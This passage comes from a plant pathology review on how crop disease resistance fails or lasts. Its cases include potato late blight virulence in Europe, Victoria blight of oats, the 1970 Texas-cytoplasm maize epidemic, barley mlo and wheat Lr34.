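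The pathogen has other ways to escape detection while keeping the effector. Some strains avoid *Rpi-vnt1* by changing how they switch on the matching effector gene. Strains escape one version of *Rpi-chc1* by turning the effector down within hours of infection. *Rpi-blb1* detects two classes of a family of related effectors, but it does not detect a member of a third class, which also suppresses the cell death that the other two would trigger.

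*Rpi-blb1* also shows that virulence can exist before anyone plants the gene. Li and colleagues found that 12 of their 652 isolates (1.8%) lacked the class of effector gene that *Rpi-blb1* mainly depends on. They could test 11 of the 12 on potatoes carrying *Rpi-blb1*, and all 11 infected the plants. The earliest came from 2000, before researchers had isolated the gene, and no variety carrying it was on the market during the study.

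These strains seem to have arisen through sexual reproduction, and most did not spread. Only one genotype appeared in more than one year (2005 and 2008). Li and colleagues consider whether losing the effector had weakened the strains, but caution that most other sexual offspring also disappeared within a year. With no *Rpi-blb1* potatoes in the fields, virulence gave the strains almost no advantage.

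### Virulence in the Netherlands since 2010

*Emergence and detection of virulence towards host encoded Late Blight resistance*, a 2026 presentation by Vossen, van den Bosch and colleagues, has the best recent figures, which come from Dutch tests in two periods. Its list of genes does not include *Rpi-blb1*.

| Resistance gene | Introduced in varieties | Virulent isolates, 2010–2014 (64 tested) | Virulent isolates, 2020–2023 (115 tested) |
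|---|---|---|---|
| *R1* | before 1970 | 100% | not tested |
| *R3a* | before 1970 | 98% | 100% |
| *R3b* | before 1970 | 96% | 96% |
| *R2* | before 1990 | 47% | 28% |
| *R8* | before 2003 | 7% | 20% |
| *Rpi-blb2* | 2006 | 8% | 15% |
| *Rpi-chc1* | 2012 | 9% | 25% |
| *R9a* | 2013 | 2% | 20% |
| *Rpi-vnt1* | 2014 | 2% | 15% |
| *Rpi-cap1* | 2023 | 0% | 1% |

Virulence to all the newer genes increased. The samples are small, and 2% of 64 isolates is a single isolate. Even if both samples were random, the increase for *Rpi-blb2* could easily be due to chance. The increases for *R9a* and *Rpi-vnt1* are too large for that.

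Vossen and colleagues attribute the increase to the introduction of varieties with single R genes. The timing fits, but the area planted was small. Varieties carrying any of six newer genes made up 0.2% of Dutch seed potato production in 2014 and 3.5% in 2025, an average of about 0.6% per gene in 2025. If a gene covers 0.6% of the crop and spores land at random, virulence takes about 360 generations to rise from 2% to 15% under the simple model of selection. A generation a week for 20 weeks a year would give only 200 in a decade.

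Selection within individual fields of resistant varieties could explain the difference, as it may have with *Yr15* in wheat. If samplers also visited such fields more often than their share of the area warranted, the percentages overstate how common virulence was nationally, and the table does not show that *Rpi-vnt1* fails in 15% of Dutch fields.

By contrast, the frequency of virulence to *R2* fell from 47% to 28%, probably because the mix of clones changed. EU36, which came to dominate Dutch fields in these years, usually cannot infect plants with *R2*, while several of the clones it displaced can. The frequency of virulence to a gene can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to that gene.

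### What a detached leaf can show

These figures come from tests on leaves rather than on crops. In the version Li and colleagues used, researchers cut leaves from the susceptible potato Désirée, with and without an added R gene, laid them on damp agar, sprayed them with spores and kept them at 15°C. After seven days, they counted an isolate as virulent if it had produced about as many spores on the leaves with the R gene as on those without it. Because the leaves otherwise match, the test isolates the effect of one gene. It can also detect a virulent strain before any grower sees the resistance fail.

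The result can depend on the plant, though. *Monitoring the Dutch Phytophtora infestans population for virulence against new R-genes* reports that either 13 or 21 isolates from 2008 were virulent on *Rpi-blb1*, depending on which potato carried the gene. For *Rpi-blb2* the count was 4 or 11. One isolate infected a leaf with both genes. (Some of the isolates came from unsprayed plots that researchers had planted with R gene potatoes as bait, which may be why they found so many more than Li's survey of commercial fields.)

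Stewart and colleagues warn that results on detached leaflets also vary with plant age and spore concentration, and they prefer tests on whole plants. *R8* is particularly hard to judge from leaflets. In the variety Sárpo Mira, which carries the gene under another name, it slows the disease but doesn't stop it, and Paluchowska and colleagues note that its effect there shows up only in field trials. A 20% virulence rate on *R8* leaves could therefore exaggerate how much protection the gene has lost.

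Virulence can also disappear in the laboratory. When Vossen and colleagues assembled a collection of virulent isolates for sequencing, 2 of the 6 that had overcome *Rpi-vnt1* lost some or all of that ability, as did 3 of the 11 that had overcome *Rpi-ber1*, a gene closely related to *Rpi-chc1*. None of the 24 isolates virulent on *R2* lost their virulence. Strains that switch an effector off might be able to switch it on again, which is impossible if they have deleted the gene. Leaf tests also can't show whether a strain will survive the winter, compete with other strains or spread across a country, so researchers have to follow the pathogen in the field to find out.

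### EU36 and EU47

EuroBlight, a network of researchers and companies, has tracked the late blight pathogen since 2013 by collecting infected leaves and identifying the pathogen's genotype from its DNA. Its main concern in recent years has been EU36, an aggressive clone that first appeared in 2013. In England, EU36 rose from 29% of samples in 2018 to 44% in 2019, according to AHDB (2021). By 2024 it accounted for 52% of samples across Europe.

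In 2025 its share fell to 31%, as Hansen, Kessel and Cooke (2026) report in *EuroBlight final data release, 2025*. That does not necessarily mean EU36 is in retreat. A warm, dry season reduced blight in western Europe, and samples from the Netherlands, Germany and Belgium dropped from more than 1,000 to 256. A larger part of the total therefore came from northern and eastern countries, where EU36 is rare and sexual reproduction produces a great variety of strains. In the west it was still the main clone, with 44% of samples in the Netherlands, 65% in France and 77% in Belgium. (EU43 and EU46, two clones that resist certain fungicides, made up 10% and 7% of the European total.)

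EU36 became dominant because it does well on ordinary potatoes, perhaps helped in some places by fungicide resistance. It did not spread by defeating the new wild-species genes, since its usual form overcomes *R3a* and *R3b* but none of the newer genes in the Dutch tests. Variants that overcame more genes then began to appear. Vossen and colleagues list one from 2020 that overcame *Rpi-vnt1* and another from 2021 that overcame *Rpi-ber1*. In 2024 they found seven kinds. Four of these overcame two genes each, including one that overcame both *Rpi-ber1* and *Rpi-cap1*, a gene that had reached farmers only the year before. Another overcame *R2*, which EU36 had previously been unable to overcome.

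Some of the jump in 2024 may be due to heavier sampling, since EuroBlight collected a record 2,900 samples that year. But EU36 now infects so many fields that even rare mutations have many chances to occur, and the mutants inherit a genotype that already competes well. Both facts make these mutants more worrying than a weak strain that overcomes the same gene.

Late in the 2024 season, blight broke through in a British organic crop that relied on *Rpi-vnt1*. Cooke and colleagues identified the strain as EU36 and found that its ability to overcome the gene remained stable in culture. In separate leaf tests, all five EU36 isolates they tried from 2024 were aggressive on Maris Piper, an ordinary susceptible variety. The researchers have not yet established how the strain overcomes *Rpi-vnt1*. Organic growers cannot use synthetic fungicides, so they lose more than other farmers when a resistance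 gene fails.

EU47 depends much more on resistant varieties. Samplers first found it in the Netherlands in 2021, and it overcomes both *R8* and *R9a*. By 2025 EuroBlight had 70 samples of it from the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland. More than half came from one group of resistant varieties, mostly Vitabella. It has no known fungicide resistance. In 2025 it appeared only in Switzerland and made up less than 1% of European samples. That is consistent with a strain that has an advantage on only a few varieties, but one dry year with limited sampling doesn't show that it has died out elsewhere. Its advantage would grow if farmers planted much more Vitabella.

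The standard DNA test might miss the next EU36 variant. Its 12 markers identify the clone but do not show which R genes a strain can overcome, so an EU36 strain that infects *Rpi-vnt1* potatoes can look the same as one that does not. Vossen and colleagues are developing a test that identifies the clone, its virulences and its fungicide resistance together, and they plan to connect it to a network of spore traps.

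## Victoria oats and Texas maize: breeding traits that made crops vulnerable

The wheat and potato genes failed because a pathogen changed until the plant could no longer detect it. In two American epidemics, a trait that breeders valued made the crop vulnerable. In the 1940s, a gene for resistance to one disease made oats susceptible to another. In 1970, most American maize (corn) carried a trait that saved seed companies labour but turned a minor leaf disease into an epidemic that destroyed about 15% of the crop.

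### Victoria oats

The fungus *Puccinia coronata* causes crown rust, a disease of oats. Breeders found a resistance gene, *Pc-2*, in an oat called Victoria and bred it into new varieties. Farmers planted these widely, and in the 1940s a different disease appeared on them. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* (Condon, Leng and colleagues, 2013) describes widespread destruction across 20 states.

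The new disease, Victoria blight, comes from the fungus *Cochliobolus victoriae*, which attacks the plant's crown, where the stem meets the roots. The disease did not depend on any change in the rust. *C. victoriae* is a necrotroph, meaning that it kills plant tissue and feeds on it. Its toxin, victorin, is a small ring of five amino acids with chlorine attached, and it harms only oats that carry the gene *Vb*.

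Condon and colleagues presume that *Vb*, named for susceptibility to blight, and *Pc-2*, named for resistance to rust, are the same gene. If so, breeders cannot keep the rust resistance while removing the susceptibility to blight, as they might with enough crosses if these were separate genes close together on a chromosome.

### How victorin uses the plant's own defence

The best explanation of how one gene could do both comes from *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that plant geneticists use as a standard laboratory species. Some *Arabidopsis* plants are susceptible to *C. victoriae*, and in 2007 Lorang and colleagues identified the gene responsible, *LOV1*. It encodes the same type of receptor as most resistance (R) genes. In 2012 the group explained what victorin does to the receptor.

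*Identification of candidate genes responsible for the susceptibility of apple* summarises the mechanism. LOV1 is a receptor that guards TRX-h5, a plant defence protein. When victorin attacks TRX-h5, the amount of free LOV1 increases. The free LOV1 then triggers the cell death that normally follows when a plant detects a pathogen, which would starve a rust but feeds *C. victoriae*.

Reviews differ slightly on the target of the toxin victorin. *Death Be Not Proud* names LOV1 itself, while *Effectors of plant-colonizing fungi and beyond* and the apple study name TRX-h5. All of them agree that the plant must have LOV1 to become diseased. The larger uncertainty is whether oats work the same way, since the detailed evidence comes from a different plant.

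A single working copy of *LOV1* is enough for disease, so about three quarters of the second generation should be susceptible, whereas in flax Flor found that about three quarters were resistant.

Selection on the fungus is also reversed. A *C. victoriae* strain that stops making victorin can no longer exploit the oats around it, so wide planting of *Pc-2* favors strains that keep making the toxin.

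Combining *Pc-2* with other crown rust resistance genes would not have prevented Victoria blight, because a single receptor that victorin can activate is enough to cause the disease, whatever other R genes the plant has. A breeder who tested the combination only against crown rust would have seen excellent results and missed this vulnerability.

Victoria blight is not a lone oddity. Condon and colleagues mention two wheat fungi, *Pyrenophora tritici-repentis* and *Stagonospora nodorum*, whose proteins match particular wheat genes much as in the gene-for-gene relationship, except that a match produces susceptibility. The apple study suggests that R genes are also involved in Alternaria blotch, a disease to which apples inherit susceptibility as a dominant trait. (The barley gene *mlo*, which stops powdery mildew, has side effects of its own with other fungi.)

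Some toxins follow the more familiar pattern and harm only plants that lack a protective gene. The maize fungus *Cochliobolus carbonum* makes one that maize can break down with an enzyme encoded by the gene *Hm1*, so adding that gene protects susceptible plants. Whether a new gene helps or harms a plant therefore depends on which fungus attacks it, and breeders can test only against the fungi they have.

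### Male-sterile maize

Maize carries its male flowers in a tassel at the top and its female flowers on the ears lower down. To make hybrid seed, a company plants two inbred lines near each other and removes the tassels from one of them, so that its ears receive pollen only from the other line. According to UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), hybrids arrived in the 1920s and covered the whole Corn Belt, the main maize region of the Midwest, by the end of the 1930s. Workers removed the tassels by hand, which was slow and expensive.

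Seed companies could use a maize line from Texas as the female parent without removing its tassels, because its plants made no working pollen. The cause was a gene in their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Mitochondria lie in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, and maize inherits them from the mother plant. Breeders called the trait Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, or cms-T.

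Farmers needed the resulting hybrids to make pollen to set grain, so seed companies used nuclear genes called restorers. *What Does the Molecular Genetics of Different Types of Restorer-of-Fertility Genes Imply?* describes how two of them, *Rf1* and *Rf2a*, together restore fertility in cms-T plants. Restoring fertility does not replace the mitochondria, so the hybrids still had the Texas cytoplasm.

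Shike explains in *When the Corn Died* that companies preferred the Texas source of male sterility to others because it did not break down in hot weather. They used it widely from the early 1960s. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90% of the maize grown in 1970 carried it, though other estimates are as low as about 80%.

Breeders used cms-T because it made seed cheaper to produce, not to protect maize from disease. The rye segment with *Sr31* likewise spread through wheat partly because it raised yield. Breeders could put the nuclear genes of almost any inbred line into Texas cytoplasm by repeated crossing. American hybrids therefore differed in thousands of nuclear genes, and the crop could have looked reasonably diverse in a survey that counted varieties or compared their pedigrees.

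### How race T's toxin kills maize cells

The fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, *Cochliobolus heterostrophus* (also called *Bipolaris maydis* or *Helminthosporium maydis*), had been a minor problem in the United States since the 1920s. The common form, race O, normally attacks only leaves. The new form, race T, also attacks stalks, husks, ears and cobs, according to Crop Protection Network's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight of Corn* (2019). Pathologists call it a race although it had no R gene to overcome. It is far more aggressive than race O on maize with Texas cytoplasm.

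The maize was vulnerable because of a mitochondrial gene called *T-urf13*. *The Role of Non-Coding RNAs in Cytoplasmic Male Sterility in Flowering Plants* traces the gene to at least seven rearrangements that joined pieces of existing mitochondrial genes. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* explains that most of the gene's protein, URF13, is encoded by DNA that normally codes for no protein.

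URF13 sits in the inner membrane of the mitochondrion, which has to maintain an electrical difference across that membrane to supply the cell with energy. Race T makes a poison called T-toxin. When T-toxin binds to URF13, the protein forms pores in the membrane, the electrical difference collapses, and the cell dies. *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* outlines this sequence. Maize with normal cytoplasm has no URF13, so the toxin has nothing to bind to.

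URF13 also makes the plants male-sterile, although researchers have not established exactly how. Breeders could not have kept the Texas sterility and removed the susceptibility by ordinary crossing, because the same protein causes both and plants inherit the gene for it only from the mother.

Making T-toxin takes much more than a small mutation. Condon and colleagues report that race T has 1.2 million more letters of DNA than race O, roughly 3% of the genome, and that this extra DNA includes the genes for making the toxin. They also compared three strains from farm fields with a reference strain of race O. The two race T strains differed from the reference at about 31,000 and 34,000 positions, and the race O strain at about 51,000. That fits the idea that race T arose once and fairly recently, although three strains are very few to judge by.

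### The epidemic of 1970

The first signs appeared on seed farms in Illinois and Iowa in 1968, according to Doyle (2001), *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President*, an online copy of a chapter from his 1985 book *Altered Harvest*. Doyle is a critic of the seed industry, and the website is openly hostile to it, but he gives the fullest chronology. Growers found the disease in southern Florida in February 1970. By mid-June it covered Florida and most of Mississippi, and by late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario.

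Warm, wet weather helped the fungus, which could produce a new generation about every ten days. The share of maize with Texas cytoplasm also mattered. Suppose race T leaves five times as many offspring as race O on cms-T plants and the same number on normal ones, and spores land at random. If a fraction *c* of the crop has Texas cytoplasm, the ratio of race T to race O grows by a factor of 1 + 4*c* each generation. When *c* is 0.1, that factor is 1.4, and the ratio increases about 29-fold in ten generations. When *c* is 0.85, the factor is 4.4, and the ratio increases about 2.7 million-fold over the same period. The fivefold advantage is invented, but any large advantage on cms-T plants gives the same kind of result.

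Terry Williams, then a new research scientist at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, told Shike that he had given his father enough seed to plant 15 acres in Indiana with a hybrid the company had not yet converted to Texas cytoplasm. That summer, farmers drove from all over to see the healthy field. Badly hit fields nearby yielded 10 to 15 bushels an acre.

Estimates of the national loss are around 15%, but they use different baselines. Bauer compares a July 1970 forecast of 83.1 bushels an acre with a December estimate of 71.7. That shortfall is closer to 14% than the 15% he gives, and it includes damage from a severe drought in some areas. Pataky (2020), a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, says the average yield fell by 16% from the previous year, largely because of the blight. Good growing weather in the northern states raised the national average and hid some of the damage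 further south, where some states lost more than half their crop.

The usual estimate of the loss is $1 billion at the time, or about $8 billion today. American consumers hardly noticed, because the country had large grain reserves and could feed other grains to livestock. Doyle cites the biologist Garrison Wilkes, who pointed out that a failure on this scale would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from maize.

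### Warnings from the Philippines and Wisconsin

Two plant breeders in the Philippines reported in 1962 and 1965 that the fungus was severely damaging some of their hybrids, whose inbred parents came from the United States and had Texas cytoplasm. They had seen the damage as early as 1957. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, says the mutation behind race T was discovered in the Philippines in 1961, though Bauer calls the race's origin unknown.

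Doyle describes how two Americans followed up the reports. Donald Duvick of Pioneer wrote in 1965 that he knew of no difference between Texas and normal cytoplasm in the United States. He suggested that the Philippine plants were less vigorous and that the local environment made this worse. Arthur Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, had tested the same inbred lines that suffered in the Philippines. In 1963, he and his colleagues exposed the lines to the fungus in both Texas and normal cytoplasm, found no difference, and did not publish the result.

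Hooker's comparison was sensible, but his fungus was not race T, so the experiment could only show that cms-T maize was safe against the strains he used. The "broad spectrum" label on wheat resistance genes has the same weakness. Hooker could have learned more by testing the Philippine fungus, though importing a foreign pathogen would have been risky.

A more direct warning came from Wisconsin and involved a different fungus. Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist at the state university, examined unusual symptoms on a seed producer's maize in autumn 1967. The disease became known as yellow leaf blight, and after a cool, wet spring in 1968 it caused problems across the state. Worf noticed that in seed fields the cms-T female rows were badly blighted while the male rows beside them had little disease. He and his colleague Deane Arny then planted inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm.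 The lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and those without it were resistant.

Worf presented these findings to seed producers in autumn 1968 and suggested that they return to normal cytoplasm for seed for use at vulnerable sites. A leading distributor of inbred seed asked him, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf's account of the meeting dates from 2020 and relies on his memory of it more than fifty years later. The findings are better documented, since he, Arny and two colleagues published on the disease in 1970.

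Hooker and his colleagues isolated race T from an Illinois field by September 1969, when the seed for the next year's crop was already in storage. In spring 1970 he wrote that, although the hybrids were varied, "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform", and that most of the crop was exposed to a pathogen that could cause an epidemic. His paper on the new race came out in August, after the epidemic had reached the Corn Belt.

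### Recovery in 1971 and 1972

Once pathologists knew the cause, seed companies could go back to normal cytoplasm and remove the tassels by hand. The switch took one cycle of seed production, and some companies grew extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. Wheat breeders who lose an R gene, by contrast, have to find another one and move it into their varieties, which can take many years.

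There was still not enough resistant seed for 1971. Doyle puts the supply of new resistant seed at about 23% of what the country needed, while Shike says there was enough resistant and partially resistant seed for half a crop. Companies sent much of it to the areas the blight had hit hardest, sold mixtures of resistant and susceptible seed in the Midwest, and sold susceptible seed in cooler or drier states. One Midwestern farmer who had a half-and-half mixture complained in June that he could not find any plants without blight.

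The second epidemic never came, mainly because of the weather. Bauer's data come from a large monitoring programme that surveyed fields across the Corn Belt every two weeks. The fungus had survived the winter there and was present earlier than in 1970. But farmers planted early in a warm, dry spring, and cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August slowed the disease. In late August, about 55% of the surveyed acreage had slight or mild blight and only about 5% had severe blight. Yields in 1971 set a record.

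By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone, and Pataky reports that the average yield was 10% higher than in any earlier year. The average price of hybrid seed rose from $13.70 a bushel in 1969 to $25 in 1974. General inflation caused part of that increase, but companies were also paying for detasselling again.

### Negligence or bad luck

The standard explanation of the epidemic comes from the National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972). It blamed "a quirk in the technology" that had made American maize plants, in one sense, as alike as identical twins, and it warned that most other major crops were also uniform and vulnerable. *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* lists the report's main recommendations: a larger number of widely grown varieties of each crop, more genetic diversity among them, and more government effort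 to collect and store old varieties. The report, which Hooker helped write, noted the Philippine papers but excused the weak response to them, partly because neither paper had warned of an epidemic.

Later accounts often assign blame more bluntly. Bruns ends by warning seed companies never again to narrow a crop's genetics so far. In *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024) object that textbooks describe the epidemic as a catastrophic error by breeders who ignored the danger of uniformity. They regard it as an unusual and unlucky result of a useful invention and present its quick end as a success for public research.

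Before yellow leaf blight, breeders had very little reason to think that cytoplasm could affect whether a plant became diseased. Hooker called the discovery "most unusual" in 1971, because the genes involved in almost all other diseases are in the nucleus. Cms-T had been widely used in the United States for years without trouble, and the one American experiment on the question had found no such effect. The epidemic also required a maize gene that arose from a series of rearrangements and a fungus with a large block of extra DNA.

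But the match between fungus and maize may have been less unlikely than it looks. The yellow leaf blight fungus makes a different toxin, PM-toxin, that acts on the same URF13 protein, according to the Joint Genome Institute. If such toxins were extremely rare, two different fungi would be unlikely to appear with them in the same few years.

Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, add to that doubt. They found relatives of the T-toxin genes in nine more fungal species, where the genes sit together in one place, while in race T they are scattered. They conclude that the gene cluster is ancient and that *C. heterostrophus* probably acquired it from another species. The two maize fungi did not exchange the genes at the time of the epidemic.

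In September 1970 the Secretary of Agriculture told President Nixon that "an unforeseen mutation" had made the disease stronger. The 2018 study suggests instead that genes of this kind existed long before any maize had Texas cytoplasm, and that wide planting of cms-T maize gave a huge advantage to any fungus with a suitable version. Some doubt remains, because the related genes probably make somewhat different toxins and nobody knows when *C. heterostrophus* acquired its own. Nobody could have searched for the genes in 1965, so their age doesn't show that breeders were careless.

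The case for negligence is stronger from autumn 1968. By then Worf had shown seed producers that Texas cytoplasm could make maize susceptible to yellow leaf blight, and they still had the summer of 1969 to grow some seed with normal cytoplasm for 1970. Doyle reports that one company, Funk Brothers, had already begun returning to an older kind of hybrid in 1968. But yellow leaf blight was a disease of cool, wet places, and Worf had recommended a change only for vulnerable sites. Farmers in Iowa later sued some sixty seed companies, claiming that the companies had known of the danger. The state's supreme court dismissed the joint case, and some farmers recovered only court costs in the individual suits that followed, so the litigation did not settle what the companies knew.

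Balint-Kurti and Pataky are probably right that nobody could have predicted race T. That explains why the flaw went unnoticed, but the size of the loss also depended on how much of the crop had the flaw. Seed companies could have limited that amount without predicting race T, by continuing to detassel some of their plants or by using other sources of sterility. Either choice would have cost money every year, and a company that made it alone would have had higher costs than its competitors.

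Planting more varieties, as the 1972 report recommended, would not have helped if all of them had Texas cytoplasm. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) is more careful on this point than the 1972 report's slogan about identical twins. It explains that crops that differ in most of their genes can still be vulnerable if they share one trait that a pathogen can exploit. Its example is the American chestnut, a genetically varied tree that an introduced fungus almost wiped out.

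Bad luck is a much weaker explanation for the later outbreak in South Africa. Breeders there still had Texas cytoplasm in their programmes in 1974, four years after the American epidemic. According to *Recent advances in the population biology and management*, a review of maize diseases in Africa, they withdrew it only after the outbreak.

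## Barley mlo and wheat Lr34: single genes that have lasted

Some single genes have protected crops for decades. European farmers have grown spring barley with *mlo*, which stops powdery mildew, since about 1979, and wheat breeders have used *Lr34* against rusts and mildew for more than a century. Tomato growers relied on *Tm-2²* for over 60 years before a new virus overcame it. The three genes work in different ways, so they probably did not all last for the same reason.

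### How *mlo* stops mildew

The fungus *Blumeria hordei* causes powdery mildew of barley by pushing through the walls of cells in the leaf's outer layer. To do this, it needs the plant to have a working copy of a gene called *Mlo*. A plant with two faulty copies (written *mlo*) builds a plug rich in callose, a tough carbohydrate, under the point of attack, and the fungus rarely gets past it. Plants seal wounds in their cell walls in much the same way.

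No receptor detects the fungus in this process, so a strain gains nothing by altering or losing an effector. It would need a way into the cell that does not depend on *Mlo*, and evolving such an ability is usually much harder than losing a gene.

Researchers first found this resistance in 1942 in an artificially induced mutant of the variety Haisa, according to Dreiseitl's *Mlo-Mediated Broad-Spectrum and Durable Resistance against Powdery Mildews* (2024). They later found it in other mutants and in Ethiopian landraces, the traditional varieties of local farmers. The *Mlo* gene is intact in the Ethiopian version, but 11 or 12 copies of a repeated stretch of DNA sit in front of it in the varieties commonly grown today, according to *Tempered mlo broad-spectrum resistance to barley powdery mildew in an Ethiopian landrace* (Ge, Deng and colleagues, 2016).

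The first three commercial barley varieties with mlo, Atem (1979), Salome (1981) and Apex (1982), all had the Ethiopian version. Alexis followed in 1986 with an induced version from a Czech mutant. *Major Genes for Powdery Mildew Resistance in Research and Breeding of Barley* describes Alexis as the most widely grown European variety of the late 1980s.

### *mlo* and its rivals in Czech trials

Czech registration trials allow a fair comparison between *mlo* and ordinary resistance (R) genes, because the varieties faced the same fungus in the same country. Dreiseitl gives average resistance scores, on which 9 means resistant, for varieties with ordinary genes:

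| Variety | R genes | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ametyst | *Mla6* | 7.2 (1971) | 4.3 (1977) |
| Spartan | *Mla9* | 8.6 (1976) | 3.4 (1983) |
| Zefir | *Mla12* | 7.0 (1978) | 3.2 (1981) |
| Koral | *Mla13*, *Mlg* | 9.0 (1977) | 5.5 (1986) |
| Krystal | *Mla13*, *Mlg* | 9.0 (1984) | 4.0 (1989) |

*Mla13* stayed effective for ten years, a long time for a barley mildew resistance gene, but by 1989 the varieties that carried it were among the most susceptible. Varieties with *mlo* have been the most resistant in these trials for 38 years. Only one of the eight spring barleys registered in the country between 1993 and 1995 had *mlo*, but 22 of the 23 registered between 2021 and 2023 did, so the fungus has had plenty of opportunity to adapt.

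In tests with many mildew isolates at several locations, only *mlo* and another gene, *Mlp*, still worked against every isolate, and researchers considered both potentially effective against all strains. But 96% of mildew samples from wild barley in Israel in 1997 could overcome *Mlp*. Czech surveys found no virulence to *Mlp* before 2012. Farmers then began growing varieties with the gene, and by 2023 almost 70% of the Czech mildew population could overcome it.

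### Signs of adaptation

Mildew can adapt to *mlo* to some extent. In one experiment, researchers grew a single field isolate on an *mlo* barley for 37 asexual cycles. By the end it formed more colonies, with more spores on each, and so produced significantly more spores per area of leaf than the original isolate.

This change is much slower than the loss of an ordinary R gene. But a laboratory culture contains far fewer spores than a barley field, so the experiment may understate how much the fungus could adapt outdoors. After *mlo* varieties had become common, tests of isolates from several places again found only limited adaptation.

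Even so, European breeders have kept *mlo* out of commercial winter barley as a precaution. Much of Europe grows both winter and spring barley. If both had *mlo*, mildew could reproduce on *mlo* plants all year, and researchers expect it would slowly become more aggressive until losses approached a level that mattered to farmers. At present the fungus spends part of the year on winter barley, where adaptation to *mlo* should give it no advantage.

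A Czech winter barley with *mlo*, KM 2099, resisted mildew well in official trials between 1990 and 1993. It was not uniform enough to register, and carrying *mlo* was another reason not to develop it further. Because of this caution about *mlo*, winter barley varieties are often susceptible to mildew, even when they carry several ordinary R genes.

### The costs of *mlo* and an edited wheat

The early *mlo* varieties often had spots of dead tissue on their leaves and yielded less grain. Breeders reported in the early 1990s that they had overcome these problems, but Ge and colleagues wrote in 2016 that every version of *mlo* found by then had harmful side effects. Both can be true, because selection for other genes can reduce the yield loss without removing its cause. Dreiseitl accepts that some varieties still develop more spotting under certain conditions, but thinks the protection is worth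 it.

Ge and colleagues also found a milder form, with only two of the DNA repeats, in an Ethiopian landrace. Plants with this form did not develop plugs spontaneously or lose much green tissue, but their resistance was partial and depended on their age.

Bread wheat has three copies of the *Mlo* gene, one from each of its ancestral sets of chromosomes, and a breeder has to disable all three for full resistance. In *mlo‐based powdery mildew resistance in hexaploid bread wheat*, Acevedo‐Garcia, Spencer and colleagues (2016) reported producing partly disabled versions without genetic engineering. Other researchers used gene editing to knock out all three copies.

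*mlo* wheat may also be more vulnerable to other diseases. *Evidence for Allele-Specific Levels of Enhanced Susceptibility of Wheat mlo Mutants* tested both kinds of plant against two other fungi. Septoria leaf blotch was no worse, but the wheat blast fungus, a relative of the rice blast strains, grew further into the leaves and tended to grow furthest in the plants that best resisted mildew. That would matter a great deal where wheat blast is common.

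Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Genome-Edited Powdery Mildew Resistance in Wheat Without Growth Penalties*, avoided the growth problem in a wheat line called Tamlo-R32. One of its three *Mlo* sites has lost about 304,000 letters of DNA. According to *CRISPR/Cas-mediated germplasm improvement and new strategies for crop protection*, this deletion changes how the chromosome folds and makes a neighbouring sugar transporter gene more active, which offsets the harm from losing *Mlo*. Li and Lin's team then reproduced the change in widely grown wheat varieties.

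Caixia Gao, one of the project's leaders, said in CRISPR Medicine News' *Multiplex CRISPR Could be Universal Path for Resistance to Major Plant Disease* that the edited varieties were fully resistant and grew normally in a greenhouse and at two field sites. In 2024 Dreiseitl still described such wheat as a future possibility. Trials at two field sites can show whether the wheat grows normally, but not how long its resistance will last or how it will cope with wheat blast.

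### *Lr34* in wheat

*Lr34* gives much weaker protection than *mlo*, but against more diseases. It slows leaf rust, yellow rust, stem rust and powdery mildew, mainly in adult plants, without killing infected cells or building callose plugs. Krattinger, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Abscisic acid is a substrate of the ABC transporter*, report that breeders had used the gene for over a century and that nobody had recorded any pathogen adapting to it. Plants with the gene also develop dead tips on their uppermost leaves, which breeders have long used to identify carriers.

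Lr34 encodes a transporter, a protein that moves molecules across a cell membrane. All wheats with Lr34 resistance have the same version of the gene, which arose through two mutations after people domesticated wheat. Krattinger and colleagues put the resistant and susceptible versions into yeast and found that both could transport abscisic acid, a hormone that helps plants respond to drought. But in living plants they could detect only the resistant version of the protein. Rice engineered to carry the resistant version showed changes in water loss and seedling growth, as if its abscisic acid had shifted.

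Kwiatek and colleagues describe more recent experiments showing that the protein also transports sinapyl alcohol, a building block of lignin, which stiffens plant cell walls. Wheats with the resistant version had thicker cell walls, which fungi penetrated less often. Researchers do not yet know whether the hormone and the lignin contribute separately or are parts of the same process.

A general change in the plant's physiology would explain why one gene slows several unrelated fungi. *Lr34* also works in other cereals, including rice, where it acts against blast. But too strong a change can harm the plant. Barley engineered to produce large amounts of the protein constantly grew very poorly, while barley that produced it only when a pathogen attacked kept the resistance and grew normally.

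Farmers cannot usually rely on *Lr34* alone. Kwiatek and colleagues note that single adult-plant genes do not protect wheat adequately when disease is heavy, whereas four or five together usually make it almost immune. *Lr34* can also strengthen an ordinary R gene. In field tests by McCallum and Hiebert, leaf rust reached an average severity of 84.3% on lines with the R gene *Lr13*, 23.8% on lines with *Lr34* and 17.7% on lines with both. *Lr13* was close to useless on its own in those fields, yet it still helped a little in combination. (The lines could have differed in other genes too, so not all of the difference need be due to these two.)

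### Tomato *Tm-2²* and a new virus

*Tm-2²* came from a wild tomato and protected the crop against tobacco mosaic virus and tomato mosaic virus. Unlike *mlo* and *Lr34*, it encodes an ordinary receptor, which detects the movement protein that the viruses need to spread from cell to cell.

Zhang, Bernards and Wang (2026), in *The durable resistance gene Tm-22 remains partially resistant*, explain why such a gene could last. In the old viruses, one amino acid in the movement protein is essential for both detection and movement, so a mutant that changes it to escape the receptor can hardly spread within the plant.

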